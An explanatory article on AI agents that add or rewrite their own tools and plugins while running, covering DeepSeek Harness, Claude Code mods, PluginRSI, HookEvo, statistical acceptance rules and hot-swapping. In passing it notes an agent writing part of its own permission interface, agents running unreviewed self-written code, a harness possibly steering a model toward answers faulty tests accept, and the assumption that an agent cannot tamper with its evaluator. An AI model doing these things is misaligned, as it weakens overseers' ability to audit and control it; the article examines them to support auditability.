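# Can an AI agent replace its own tools while running and stay auditable?

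## How an agent's tools can change while it runs

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, using a language model to choose each step. For example, an agent asked for last quarter's sales totals might list a folder of spreadsheets, open one, find that a column is missing, and open another. In the simplest design, the agent's tools, such as the one it uses to open files, stay the same until somebody shuts it down and installs a new version. Several agents released or updated in 2026 let a user, an outside programmer or the agent itself add or replace tools while it is working. This is convenient, but it makes it harder to work out afterwards which tools the agent had at a given moment, who approved them and what they did.

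### The parts of an agent

An agent's *model* is the trained neural network that determines the agent's next step. The agent's tools can change while the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, stay the same.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines a *harness* as the software and configuration that govern how a model runs in its environment. According to the paper, a harness runs the loop of steps, provides tools, assembles the text that the model reads before each step, shortens that text when it grows too long, keeps memory, and divides work among several loops. It also supplies permissions, logs and sandboxes (closed-off spaces for running code).

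A *tool* is a function that the model can call. The model only produces text, so to read a file, it writes the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. In a tutorial for one current harness, the cloud company Qiniu registers a tool with just a name, its parameters, the form of its output and the function to execute. A spreadsheet reader, for example, might be named `read_sheet`, take a file name and a sheet name, and return rows. The model normally receives this description but not the function's code.

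A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Upstash, a database vendor that distributes skills for its own products, describes the format as a file named SKILL.md plus optional supporting files. A spreadsheet skill could include the fact that regional offices put their totals in the last row and an instruction to check the currency before adding anything up.

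A *plugin* is a separately packaged part of the harness that has a declared interface and can be added or removed. In Anthropic's office agent Cowork, a plugin bundles skills, data connections, commands and sub-agents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Cowork gets plugins that turn Claude into a specialized assistant*. In other systems, a plugin can be a more fundamental part of the agent, such as its memory or the loop that controls when the agent stops.

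Tools can also come from outside the harness. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format through which an agent finds and calls tools provided by a separate program, called an MCP server. The harness connects to the server, requests a list of its tools with each one's name, description and expected inputs, and passes the list to the model. When the model calls a tool, the server runs the code and returns the result. The server may run on the user's own machine or remotely, and in Anthropic's coding agent the name of each of its tools includes the server's name, as Agent Context's *Claude Code*, an unsigned guide, explains.

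An MCP server can also notify the harness that its tool list has changed, and the harness then requests the list again. A new tool can therefore appear mid-session even if nobody has changed the agent's own files. The notice doesn't cover cases where the operator of a remote server rewrites the code behind a tool such as `read_sheet` but leaves its list entry the same. The user also has no copy of the old code to compare with the new.

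### What changes, and who changes it

The simplest change is to *add* a tool. For example, an agent that could only read plain text might get `read_sheet`, which adds one entry to the model's list of tools.

Somebody can also *revise* a tool, changing its behaviour but not its name or inputs. For example, a German spreadsheet may use "1.234" to mean one thousand two hundred and thirty-four. The old version of `read_sheet` returned a number slightly above one, while the new version recognises the German format and returns the right figure. Wei and colleagues point out that stable interfaces make such replacements easier to check locally, but that changed outputs can cause faults outside the edited part. If another tool had been multiplying German figures by a thousand to compensate for the old error, its totals would now be wrong even though its own code had not changed.

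The least visible change is to switch *which plugin supplies a service*. Suppose that `read_sheet` opens files through the harness's storage service. On Monday a plugin for the local disk supplies that service, and on Tuesday a plugin for the company's shared drive does. The code and description of `read_sheet` are unchanged, but "sales.xlsx" may now be a different file. Wei and colleagues call this a change in plugin composition, and it can affect even memory or the agent loop. They add that a revision can belong to more than one of their categories, as when a new storage plugin includes its own version of `read_sheet`.

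Anyone inspecting the system needs different records to detect each kind of change. They can detect an added tool by comparing the tool lists from Monday and Tuesday. They also need the code to detect a revision, and the harness's configuration as it stood at the time to detect a change of supplier.

Each of these changes can come from the harness's developer, a third party or the agent. The developer might release a better `read_sheet` in a numbered version that every user gets. A third party might publish an alternative reader as a plugin or run one on an MCP server. Third-party code tends to keep changing after the user has chosen it. For example, Anthropic's directory for Claude picks up new plugin versions from changes on GitHub and checks them again, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic centraliza la publicación de plugins para Claude en un nuevo portal* (2026).

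Wei and colleagues describe a real case in which the agent itself was the source of new tools. A plugin for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets it generate tools during a task and keep them for later tasks. In a simulated office workload, the spreadsheets came from different regions of a company and varied in language and content, but needed similar calculations. Codex wrote one tool for looking up values in batches and another for summaries.

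Most of the code a coding agent writes is the product the user asked for, not a change to the agent itself. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, count a script as part of the agent only once the agent keeps it as a component and uses it in later work, whether in the same task or another. Wei and colleagues are stricter, requiring the agent to store the change and load it in a later run. Both definitions suit the study of learning but are too narrow for an audit. A `read_sheet` tool that the agent writes, uses once and deletes meets neither definition, but it can still send the sales figures to the wrong address.

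Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, wrote small programs and kept them in a library so it could combine them. Live-SWE-agent, from 2025, wrote its own utilities while repairing software. In 2026 the practice of agents writing their own tools moved into widely used products, and it now extends well beyond tools to other parts of the harness.

### DeepSeek Harness

The clearest current case is DeepSeek Harness, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released as open source on 13 August 2026. It is still a developer preview, and DeepSeek warns that later versions will break compatibility. Its slogan is "Everything is a plugin. Every run is traceable." DeepSeek treats models, tools, skills, sessions, sandboxes, storage, loops, scheduling and the user interface as plugins. A developer can swap any of them in a configuration file without editing the harness's source code. A framework named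 Cordis mounts and unmounts the plugins.

The harness has four modes. Standard mode gives the agent the full set of tools. In Code mode, the model writes code that combines several rounds of tool calls. Minimal mode provides only a command line and a file editor, so that developers can measure how a model performs with little help from the harness. Creator mode is for changing the agent. It supports inspecting the harness as it runs, testing new plugins in memory, and combining plugins into new modes.

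Starry Hope's *DeepSeek Harness Coding Agent on Omarchy* (2026) describes a first-hand test of Creator mode on Omarchy, a version of Linux. The testers asked the agent to create, install and turn on a plugin that would show a desktop notification whenever the agent finished a task. The agent queried the running harness for the events and services that a plugin can use, looked up how Omarchy sends notifications, and wrote the plugin as a folder with a handful of files. It then installed the plugin and turned it on. The plugin's first real notification was for the task that had produced it, and showed a time of 6 minutes 6 seconds and a total of 8,662,332 tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The run cost about seven cents and needed no restart.

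Omarchy starts the harness with full access, so the agent runs commands without asking first. The testers had approved the plugin's purpose in one sentence of their request, but nobody was required to read the code before it ran. The request also wouldn't be a good record of the code, because the agent can build different things from similar prompts. In another job, Starry Hope gave it nearly the same prompt twice, and it built a small web server the first time and a script without a server the second.

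One successful notification plugin is weak evidence about Creator mode in general. DeepSeek's showcase of 2 November included seven demonstrations, among them a video editor and a reader for scientific papers, but Thomas reports in *DeepSeek Creator Mode* that DeepSeek acknowledges some of those plugins took several exchanges to refine. Some plugins also require a restart, which Composio's *Best plugins for DeepSeek Harness every developer should use in 2026* (2026) lists among its installation steps.

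"Everything" also needs a qualification. noze's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026) reviewed the documentation three days after the release and found that DeepSeek had marked 26 of 56 services as intended extension points and 29, including the session log and the tool registry, as core. The agent loop had its own label and could be replaced by changing one entry in a configuration file. The slogan therefore describes how DeepSeek packages the parts and is not an invitation to replace all of them.

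The number of plugins has grown very fast. Kanaries' *How to Use DeepSeek Harness* (2026) counted 11,944 public GitHub repositories under the project's plugin label on 26 August, less than two weeks after the release. In early November, DeepSeek reported about 35,000 third-party plugins and said that about 60% of active users had made or installed at least one. IT之家's *DeepSeek Harness* reported these figures in Chinese on 5 November, and Global Times' *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users* cites them from DeepSeek's X account, along with 1.54 million daily users on 4 November.

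These are the company's own numbers. *DeepSeek’s AI agent platform hits 1.54 million daily users*, in The Business Times, gives the 60% as the share of users who *built* a plugin. That is almost certainly a slip, since both other accounts say "made or installed", and a month earlier DeepSeek had said that about 60% of users were *using* third-party plugins. The reported figures do not separate plugins that people wrote from plugins that an agent wrote, though that breakdown would be the most useful figure here. The Business Times also reports DeepSeek as saying that the plugins vary in sophistication.

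DeepSeek has been slower to build controls over where plugins come from. In mid-August, noze found no documented plugin registry, no signing (a cryptographic proof of who published a package) and no list of permitted plugins. Installation meanwhile became easier. In the late-September desktop version, a user types a package name into a page and the plugin installs, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek Harness 崔添翼*. IT之家 also reported that DeepSeek said in its November statement it would improve plugin security and build an official marketplace.

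### Claude Code and Codex

Just after the August release, OhmyNews' *딥시크 하네스 오픈소스 공개, AI에이전트 경제의 문법* contrasted DeepSeek's design with those of Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It described those two as finished bodies with slots for extensions, and said DeepSeek had taken the body itself apart. The contrast with Claude Code has since weakened. Claude Code users could already install plugins with a command, and Anthropic's examples included a plugin for making plugins. On 1 October 2026 Anthropic added *mods*, short pieces of code that run inside Claude Code before, after or instead of an event such as a tool call.

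ITmedia's *「フックではもう物足りない」 Claude Codeの動作を自分で変える「mod」でどこまでできる？* (2026) explains that Claude Code can write a mod, install it and load it into the running session without a restart. Mods run outside any sandbox, with the same privileges as Claude Code. Anthropic has turned some built-in functions into mods and plans to convert more, until users can strip Claude Code down to a small core and add back what they need. The result would be close to DeepSeek's design, reached from the opposite direction. DeepSeek has also added an experimental layer for running Claude Code mods. Its programmer, Cui Tianyi, said the layer's main purpose is to test whether mods offer roughly a subset of what DeepSeek's plugins can do, IT之家 reported. Not all mods run on it yet.

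Starry Hope's *Claude Code Themes and Mods on Omarchy* (2026) describes how Claude Code wrote four mods for itself, tested them and fixed the faults it found. One mod puts a card on the desktop with buttons to approve or deny the agent's next edit. The agent therefore wrote part of the interface its user uses to give it permission, although Anthropic's documentation rules out mods that change what the permission prompt itself shows.

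Exame's *DeepSeek Harness chega a 1,54 milhão de usuários por dia* (2026) notes that Codex also takes extensions. In the spreadsheet case, the ability to write and keep tools came from such an extension.

### Two claims to test

Live tool change has two attractions for its supporters, and they rest on separate claims.

The first claim is that the agent's tools get better. Wei and colleagues distinguish self-evolution, the process of updating, from self-improvement, a gain established by comparison. Starry Hope's notification plugin ran and did what the testers had asked, but one working example cannot show whether writing and keeping such plugins improves an agent's work.

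The second claim is that **each change stays open to audit**, meaning that an outsider can establish what changed, who approved it and what the new component did without relying on the agent's word. For the notification plugin, the outsider would need the exact code that ran, a reason to count the testers' one sentence as approval of that code, and evidence that the plugin only sent notifications. DeepSeek promises traceable *runs* in its slogan and logs everything in the model's context. Plugin code that runs outside that context is harder to audit.

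Whether an agent improves its tools is a separate question from whether its changes can be audited. An agent could write itself an excellent spreadsheet reader that nobody can reconstruct a month later, or it could keep a complete and accurate record of a reader that got worse with every revision.

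## When a self-made tool counts as an improvement

A tool that an agent writes for itself is an improvement only if the agent does better work afterwards. Suppose the agent from the earlier example gets a German spreadsheet wrong, rewrites `read_sheet` and then returns the right total. This shows only that the new version can read that one file. If it now misreads American files, where "1.234" means slightly more than one, the agent might do worse work over a year than it did before.

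A self-made tool therefore counts as an improvement here only if the agent scores higher with it than without it on *held-out tasks*, meaning test tasks that played no part in making or choosing the tool. Zhou and colleagues put the comparison into a formula. Write $A$ for the agent before the update, $A'$ for the agent after it, and $s(A, q; B)$ for the score that agent $A$ reaches on task $q$ within a budget $B$. The gain is

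$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,[\,s(A', q; B) - s(A, q; B)\,]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{q}$ is the average over the kind of task for which somebody claims the improvement. The same budget applies to both agents because an agent that gets more attempts or more computing time will often score higher with no better tools. The range of tasks matters just as much. Somebody who claims only that the new `read_sheet` handles German files better can average over German files, but a claim about the whole company has to include the American ones.

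Zhou and colleagues distinguish this gain from the amount of *change*, which they measure as the distance between the old and new agents' action probabilities in the same situation. A distance of zero means the update makes no difference in that situation, while a large distance can mean the agent got better or worse. They also point out that a new skill can advise an agent to do what it would have done anyway, so even heavy use of a tool is weak evidence that it helps. For the same reason, DeepSeek's count of third-party plugins measures activity rather than improvement.

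### The first task can cost more

In the simulated office workload described earlier, Codex had to write its own tools before it could use them on the first task. Wei and colleagues report that the tools cut its tool calls on that task from 13 to 3, but token use rose 15.7%, from 41,119 to 47,572, and completion time rose 54.9%, from 15.49 to 24.00 seconds.

Wei and colleagues also give a separate running total for five similar tasks from the same demonstration. Subtracting each total from the next shows what each task cost compared with Codex without the toolmaking plugin.

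| Task | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4,895 more | 6.74 more |
| Second | 24,802 fewer | 10.71 fewer |
| Third | 27,468 fewer | 4.47 fewer |
| Fourth | 30,167 fewer | 5.43 fewer |
| Fifth | 32,809 fewer | 9.10 fewer |

By the end of the second task, the tools had saved more tokens and time than Codex had spent making them, putting it 19,907 tokens and 3.97 seconds ahead. After the fifth task, its lead had grown to 110,351 tokens and 22.97 seconds.

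These two reports give different figures for the first task. The totals imply an extra 6,453 tokens and 8.51 seconds, but the running series starts at 4,895 tokens and 6.74 seconds. Wei and colleagues could not resolve the difference and warn against combining the figures into one history. They also ask for repeated runs, equal budgets and equal quality of work before anyone credits the plugin with the savings. Equal quality matters most because the token and time figures don't measure whether the answers were right. Yifei Shen, the paper's corresponding author, also owns the plugin's code repository, which is another reason for an outside replication.

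Doing the same work with fewer resources would count as an improvement if the savings hold up, but only for work that recurs. An agent that wrote the same tools for a single spreadsheet would have used more time and tokens without any benefit.

### How PluginRSI evolves a plugin

*PluginRSI* (Shi, Miao and colleagues, 20 October 2026) reports a much larger test of whether rewriting plugins makes an agent better. Its harness consists of a set of plugins and a *workflow*, which is the code that controls when each plugin runs and what happens to the result. The plugins include tools, skills, memory and roles (instructions that tell the model what job it is doing).

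Shi and colleagues start the search with a library of 75 plugins, which they adapted from published research and existing agents such as DeepSeek Harness and inspected by hand. The initial harness uses only four: a coder role, a command-line tool, a debugging skill and a memory for earlier observations. During the search, the same model serves as both *solver* and *proposer*. The solver attempts the tasks, and the proposer, which runs with higher reasoning effort, reads the records of those attempts and writes changes to the harness. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and some of the final tests use a different model as the solver.

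Each round begins with eight separate attempts to improve a plugin. For each attempt, the search program picks 20 practice tasks, ten that the current harness solved and ten that it failed. The proposer studies those runs, chooses a plugin and writes a new version of it. The workflow and the other plugins stay the same, so a difference in score must come from the new version or from chance. The solver then retries the 20 tasks, and if it solves more than ten, the new version goes into the library.

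One successful rewrite replaced the command-line tool. The old version ran a command and returned its output, shortened if necessary. The new version searches the full output for signs of failure before shortening it, catches failed tests even when the command reported success, and adds advice on what to try next. With the new version, the solver completed 14 of the 20 tasks, including five it had failed with the old one, but it failed one task it had previously completed.

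The round ends with *recomposition*. The proposer picks a set of plugins from the enlarged library and rewrites the workflow around them, but it can't edit the plugins at this stage. The solver then runs the new harness on all the practice tasks, and the new harness replaces the current one only if it scores higher. With 400 practice tasks, a round takes 8 × 20 + 400 = 560 runs, so the search of 15 rounds takes 8,400 runs. Over those rounds, the library grew from 75 plugins to 132.

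A plugin's admission to the library is weak evidence of improvement, because 20 tasks are few and the solver's results vary from run to run. Suppose that three of the ten solved tasks and three of the ten failed ones each had a 50% chance of being solved on any run, and that the other 14 always came out the same way. Running the unchanged plugin again would then beat the recorded score about 34% of the time. Shi and colleagues tell the proposer that a gain on the 20 tasks is a reason to try a plugin but doesn't guarantee a gain on the full set.

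### What a hundred held-out tasks can show

Shi and colleagues' main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems with tests that check each repair. They used 400 for practice and held out the other 100. For command-line work, they split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 59 practice tasks and 30 held-out ones. The strongest automatic method they compared against was Meta-Harness, which rewrites the whole harness at once.

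| Held-out test | Model | Tasks | PluginRSI | Meta-Harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 65% | 55% | 10 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | Kimi-K3 | 100 | 69% | 63% | 6 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Kimi-K3 | 30 | 73.3% | 66.7% | 2 tasks |

A different draw of 100 tasks would have given different scores. The standard error of a success rate $p$ on $n$ tasks is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 4.8 percentage points for a score of 65% on 100 tasks. If we treat the two scores in each row as independent, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 6.9 points and a 95% range of roughly −3.5 to +23.5. The 95% range is about −7 to +19 for the 6-point difference and about −16 to +30 for Terminal-Bench.

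Assuming independence is too pessimistic here, since both harnesses faced the same tasks. A paired comparison counts only the tasks that one harness solved and the other missed. If PluginRSI solved 15 problems that Meta-Harness missed and missed 5 that Meta-Harness solved, a split at least that lopsided would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If the counts were 20 and 10, the difference would still be ten tasks, but the probability would be about 10%. Shi and colleagues report totals without this breakdown. On Terminal-Bench the breakdown would hardly help, because even the best case, two tasks gained and none lost, would produce a split that lopsided by chance half the time.

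PluginRSI led in all six combinations of proposer and solver that Shi and colleagues tried on the held-out SWE-bench tasks. This adds some support, though all six share the same 100 tasks and only two evolved harnesses. The results make an advantage over Meta-Harness likely but don't establish it.

The evidence for improvement over the *starting point* is much stronger. Shi and colleagues give no separate held-out score for their initial harness, but they modelled it on a plain loop of reasoning and acting (ReAct), which they did test. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the plain loop solves 39% of the held-out problems and the evolved harness solves 65%. The 26-point difference has a 95% range of about 13 to 39 points. However, adding a few worked examples to the plain loop's prompt raises its score to 55%, so much of the gain was available without evolving any plugins. With Kimi-K3, the examples help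 less, raising the score from 41% to 47%, while the evolved harness reaches 69%.

The gain is also hard to credit to any single plugin. The Kimi-K3 score fell from 69% to 57% when Shi and colleagues removed the step that rewrites individual plugins, and to 59% when they removed recomposition. Giving Meta-Harness the same plugin library raised its score by just one task. The evidence supports a particular combination of plugins and workflow, so a user who copied the new command-line tool into another harness couldn't assume the same benefit.

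In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind these scores, as a measure of coding ability. Its audit found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had tests that reject correct repairs, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI chose those 138 because models often failed them, so the rate for the whole set may be lower. Faulty tests affect comparisons between two harnesses less than absolute scores, since both harnesses face the same tests with the same model. Still, a harness could gain points by steering the model towards answers that a faulty test accepts. The held-out problems also come from the same software projects as the practice ones, and half of them are from Django, so the scores don't show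 how the plugins would do on unfamiliar projects.

One of the paper's more striking results does not meet the held-out condition. Shi and colleagues report that a new search reached 69% after two rounds when it started with the evolved library, and 65% when it didn't. But they explain in the appendix that the new search practised on the 100 held-out tasks, so both percentages are scores on tasks the search had practised on. The comparison may still show that an evolved library speeds up a new search.

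Finally, Shi and colleagues searched for a better agent offline and froze each harness before its final test. No plugin changed while the agent was working on a held-out task, so the scores are not evidence about replacing tools while an agent is running.

### Tools written in the middle of a task

Live-SWE-agent changes its tools while running. In *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model only a command line and told it that it could write scripts to use as tools. After every step, the harness adds a message prompting the model to consider whether a new tool would help. One problem involved MARC files, a format for library records. The agent wrote a script to print these files in readable form and used it to study the test cases. The need for such a script would have been hard to predict before the agent looked at the problem.

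Across all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, this raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate from 70.6% to 75.4% and GPT-5's from 65.0% to 68.4%. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5-Mini gained about three points each. The budgets were close but unequal, since the average cost with Claude rose from 56 to 68 cents a problem.

No individual tool in this experiment meets the definition of an improvement. The agent uses each script on the problem that prompted it and then discards it, and Xia and colleagues leave reusing tools on later tasks to future work. They tested the practice of making tools, which stayed the same across the 500 problems. An agent that followed this practice did better on average than one that did not.

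Even then, the tools may not explain all of the improvement. In a smaller test on 50 problems, Claude solved 62% without making tools, 64% when the opening instructions invited it to make them, and 76% when it also got the reminder after each step. The reminder accounts for almost all of the gain, yet it barely raised the number of tools, from 2.92 to 3.28 per problem. Xia and colleagues think the reminder prompts the agent to make tools that fit the problem better. But pausing to reflect may help whether or not the agent makes a tool. They did not test an agent that is reminded to reflect but makes no tools, which would separate these explanations.

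Toolmaking can also hurt performance. GPT-5-Nano, a much weaker model, fell from 44% to 14% on the same 50 problems. Xia and colleagues found that the model did not understand the purpose of custom tools and often got stuck in a loop. This is a good reason to measure the gain separately for each model that will use a tool or a toolmaking method.

### Letting the host decide

In Live-SWE-agent, the model itself decides whether a tool is worth making and using, while in *HookEvo* (Huang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) the *host*, the program that runs the experiment, decides by comparing scores. HookEvo is built on DeepSeek Harness. Qwen3-4B, a small model with fixed weights, carries out the tasks, and a stronger model, the *improver*, reads its failures and proposes one change per round.

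The host then runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks with the same random seeds, and counts how many failures the change fixed and how many successes it broke. It keeps the new harness only if the score on these tasks rises and the plugins' output to the model differs between the two harnesses in at least one run. Without the second condition, the host could credit a lucky run to code that did nothing. If there are separate validation tasks, the score on those must not fall.

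Only one of the four benchmarks, a set of command-line problems called OSBench, has such tasks, and it has 20. On the other three, the host judged each change on the same batch of tasks whose failures had prompted it. A harness could therefore survive by fitting that batch, and only the final test could show whether it had improved. Even the final results depend partly on selection using the test tasks, because Huang and colleagues tested several saved versions from each search and report the highest average.

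This selection weakens the comparison with rival methods. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, HookEvo scores 95.4%, and the best rival that Huang and colleagues ran scores 87.8%. They report no variation across three HookEvo runs, but those runs used the same 109 tasks, and the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is about 2 points. However, Qwen3-4B scores only 16.5% without an evolved harness, and picking the best of several versions can't plausibly explain a rise of 79 points.

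HookEvo also shows a drawback of changing one plugin at a time. On ALFWorld, one component can record what the agent is carrying, and another can use that record to check the agent's next move. Either component may leave the score unchanged without the other, so a host that tests each change alone may discard both. When Huang and colleagues let the strongest improver, GPT-6.1 Sol, rewrite several parts together so that the check could use the record, the score rose by 62 points over the best version with independent parts. The same freedom gave Sol an average gain of 25.9 points over editing instructions alone, but gave the two weaker improvers only 7.2 and 5.8. On OSBench, Sol's best harness added only a written instruction on which files to inspect and what to count, with no new executable mechanism.

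Testing one plugin at a time makes it easier to see what caused a gain, but testing several together can reveal gains that no single change would produce.

### An acceptance rule with a stated risk of error

HookEvo's host accepts any rise in the training score. Wei and colleagues derive a stricter rule, which limits the chance of accepting a change that doesn't improve the agent. They measure *loss* instead of score, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), so an improvement is a negative change.

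In each of $T$ rounds, the host takes at most $K$ finished candidates and only afterwards draws $m$ fresh tasks, which must be independent of each other and of how the candidates were produced. It runs the current harness and each candidate on all $m$ tasks, and for each task subtracts the current harness's loss from the candidate's. For each candidate, the average of these differences is the measured change, $\hat\Delta$. It estimates the true change, $\Delta$, which is the average difference over all tasks of that kind.

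Each difference lies between −1 and 1. For such quantities, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits the chance that the true change is worse than the measured one by $t$ or more:

$$P(\Delta - \hat\Delta \ge t) \le e^{-mt^2/2}$$

Over the whole process the host makes up to $KT$ comparisons, and a mistake in any of them could let in a bad update. To keep the total risk below $d$, it can allow each comparison a risk of $d/(KT)$. Setting $e^{-mt^2/2}$ equal to $d/(KT)$ and solving for $t$ gives the safety margin. The host accepts a candidate only if

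$$\hat\Delta + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(KT/d)}{m}} < 0$$

The measured gain must be larger than the margin. With four candidates a round, 50 rounds and a total risk of 5%, $KT/d$ is 4,000 and its natural logarithm is about 8.29. The number of fresh tasks needed then depends on the size of the gain.

| Measured gain to accept | Fresh tasks needed per round |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 415 |
| 10 points | about 1,660 |
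| 5 points | about 6,640 |
| 2 points | about 41,500 |
| 1 point | about 166,000 |

A set of 400 tasks, the size of PluginRSI's practice set, gives a margin of 20.4 points. Accepting 5-point gains over 50 rounds would take about 332,000 fresh tasks in total, and the host would have to run each one on the current harness and on up to four candidates. Even then, the host would reject a candidate whose true gain is exactly 5 points about half the time, because its measured gain would fall below 5.

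The number of tasks needed depends mostly on how small a gain the test must detect. Halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks, whereas going from one comparison to 200 multiplies it by less than three. For one comparison on PluginRSI's 100 held-out tasks, the rule requires a margin of 24.5 points. The 10-point lead over Meta-Harness falls well short, and the 26-point lead over the plain loop just passes.

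The rule is conservative, though. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the old and new harnesses could get opposite results on every task. In practice, both get the same result on most tasks. If results changed on only 15% of tasks and the host knew this in advance, a bound that uses that figure, such as Bernstein's inequality, would need about 1,200 tasks instead of 6,640 for a 5-point gain. Dividing the risk among all the comparisons is also conservative, because evaluation errors for similar candidates tend to occur together. An update rejected under this rule may therefore still be a good one that lacked enough evidence.

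Fresh tasks are the hardest requirement to meet. Wei and colleagues name two existing methods, HarnessBank and Self-Harness, that the guarantee doesn't cover because they reuse the same tasks to check successive updates. PluginRSI reuses its 400 practice tasks in all 15 rounds. Keeping the tasks secret from the agent isn't enough, because every decision to accept or reject a change carries some information about them into the next version. Repeating each task several times is also of limited help, because it averages out the luck in individual runs but doesn't add new tasks.

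Even with a fresh sample, the host can measure only what the *evaluator*, the program or person that scores the work, can detect. Suppose the evaluator's average loss for a harness can differ from the true average by up to $\eta$. It might understate the new harness's loss by $\eta$ and overstate the old one's by the same amount, so Wei and colleagues add $2\eta$ to the margin. If $\eta$ is 2.5 points, the rule can never accept a measured gain of 5 points, no matter how many tasks the host uses. The guarantee also assumes that the agent cannot tamper with the evaluator.

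### Small losses add up

An agent's average score can rise while the agent gets worse at something its users depend on. If an agent handles ten kinds of spreadsheet equally often, an update that adds 6 points to its score on nine of them and takes 40 points off the tenth raises the average by 1.4 points. With enough tasks, the acceptance rule would approve that update, and a regional office that sends the tenth kind would find its totals wrong.

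One remedy is to set a limit on how much an update may harm each kind of task. Wei and colleagues show that these limits add up. If $\varepsilon_u$ is the loss that update $u$ may cause on an old kind of task, then after several updates the total loss on that kind can be as large as

$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_n$$

An allowance of half a point per update permits a fall of up to 25 points over 50 updates, enough to take an agent from 80% to 55% on German spreadsheets. Later updates may repair some of the damage, but comparing each update only with the one before it would not reveal the overall decline. The host also has to compare the current agent with a much older version.

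Small allowances are also hard to enforce. With the same inequality and numbers as before, a host that measured no change on German spreadsheets would need over 660,000 German tasks to rule out a loss of more than half a point. An organisation that writes such a limit into its policy is therefore unlikely to be able to check it this way.

In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the tasks the current agent fails from those it already solves. An update's overall gain is its improvement on the failed tasks plus its change on the solved tasks, each weighted by how common those tasks are. The update is safe to adopt if the weighted improvement on failed tasks is larger than the greatest possible weighted loss on solved tasks.

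The weights matter because the same tool can improve one agent and harm another. In its trial, PluginRSI's new command-line tool repaired five of ten failed tasks and broke one of ten solved ones, for a score of 14 out of 20. If these rates held in general, then for an agent that solves 60% of its tasks, the tool would repair half of the remaining 40% and break a tenth of the 60%, a net gain of 14 percentage points. For an agent that already solves 90%, it would repair 5 points' worth of tasks and break 9, a net loss of 4.

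Cai and colleagues turn the condition into a validation rule with two gates. The measured contribution from failed tasks must reach a set threshold, and the average size of the change on solved tasks, whether up or down, must stay below a set limit. The threshold must be high enough to cover all of that permitted change plus the errors in all the estimates. If an agent fails 40% of its tasks and the limit is 5 points, the repairs must add more than 3 points to the overall score. If each of the three estimates could be off by 2 points, the requirement rises to about 6.3 points.

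Under this rule, the guaranteed gains of successive updates add up, even though each update depends on the ones before it. The host also needs fresh reference data after every adoption, because the new agent solves and fails different tasks from the old one. The guarantee covers only the overall average, so results on particular tasks can still drift. Continued improvement isn't guaranteed either. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which a successful first update leaves the agent unable to generate another qualifying update.

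Their two-gate rule also can't confirm improvements above a certain success rate, though further improvements may exist. As an agent gets better, it has fewer failures left to repair, and eventually the possible repairs can no longer cover the permitted change and the measurement error. With a limit of 5 points and a combined error of 5 points, this happens at a success rate of about 90% for an agent scored only on whether it solves each task. Cai and colleagues propose a second rule that can confirm some of the gains above that level by measuring a candidate's actual losses on solved tasks instead of assuming the worst. The remaining gains are smaller, however, and confirming them can take more and more test tasks.

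## Replacing a component without restarting the agent

Once somebody has tested a new `read_sheet` and decided to use it, the simplest way for the harness to put it into service is to stop the agent, install the new version and start the agent again. But a restart discards whatever the process held only in memory, such as open connections, caches and half-finished calculations. Rebuilding these can take seconds to minutes (Shi, Zhang and Cui, 2026, *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability*). An agent that often rewrites its tools would keep interrupting its own work. *Hot-swapping* avoids this by replacing a component while the rest of the system keeps running.

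A hot swap is clean if it meets four conditions:

- The old component leaves nothing behind in the harness except the record of what it did.
- Every component that relied on the old one learns of the change.
- Work in progress comes out right.
- If the new component fails to load, the old one goes back into service.

Replacing `read_sheet` carelessly might leave two tools with that name in the model's list, or leave a summary tool that still calls the deleted version.

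### How Cordis undoes a plugin's changes

Shi, Zhang and Cui's paper describes Cordis, the framework that mounts and unmounts plugins in DeepSeek Harness. Suppose that when `read_sheet` starts, it adds itself to the tool list and registers with the harness for notifications of spreadsheet changes, so that it can discard old copies. In Cordis, a plugin makes such changes through a shared object called the *context*, and each change comes with an *inverse*, a function that undoes it. Here, one inverse takes the tool off the list and the other cancels the notifications. Cordis stores the inverses and runs them in reverse order when it removes the plugin.

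Write $\gamma_0$ for the context before the plugin starts, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for the context after each change. The inverses $g_1$ and $g_2$ must satisfy $g_1(\gamma_1) = \gamma_0$ and $g_2(\gamma_2) = \gamma_1$. Running them in reverse order then gives

$$g_1(g_2(\gamma_2)) = g_1(\gamma_1) = \gamma_0$$

The same argument works for any number of changes. Each inverse only has to work in the state that its own change produced, so it can depend on what was there before the change. For example, if the list already had a `read_sheet` entry, the inverse can put that entry back instead of leaving the list without one.

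In a real system, other plugins make changes in the meantime. If a mail plugin has since added `send_mail`, restoring a saved copy of the whole tool list would delete that tool too, while an inverse that removes only `read_sheet` would leave it in place. Shi, Zhang and Cui prove that removal still works when changes from different plugins are interleaved, if those changes are independent, meaning that no component could observe a difference if they were made in another order.

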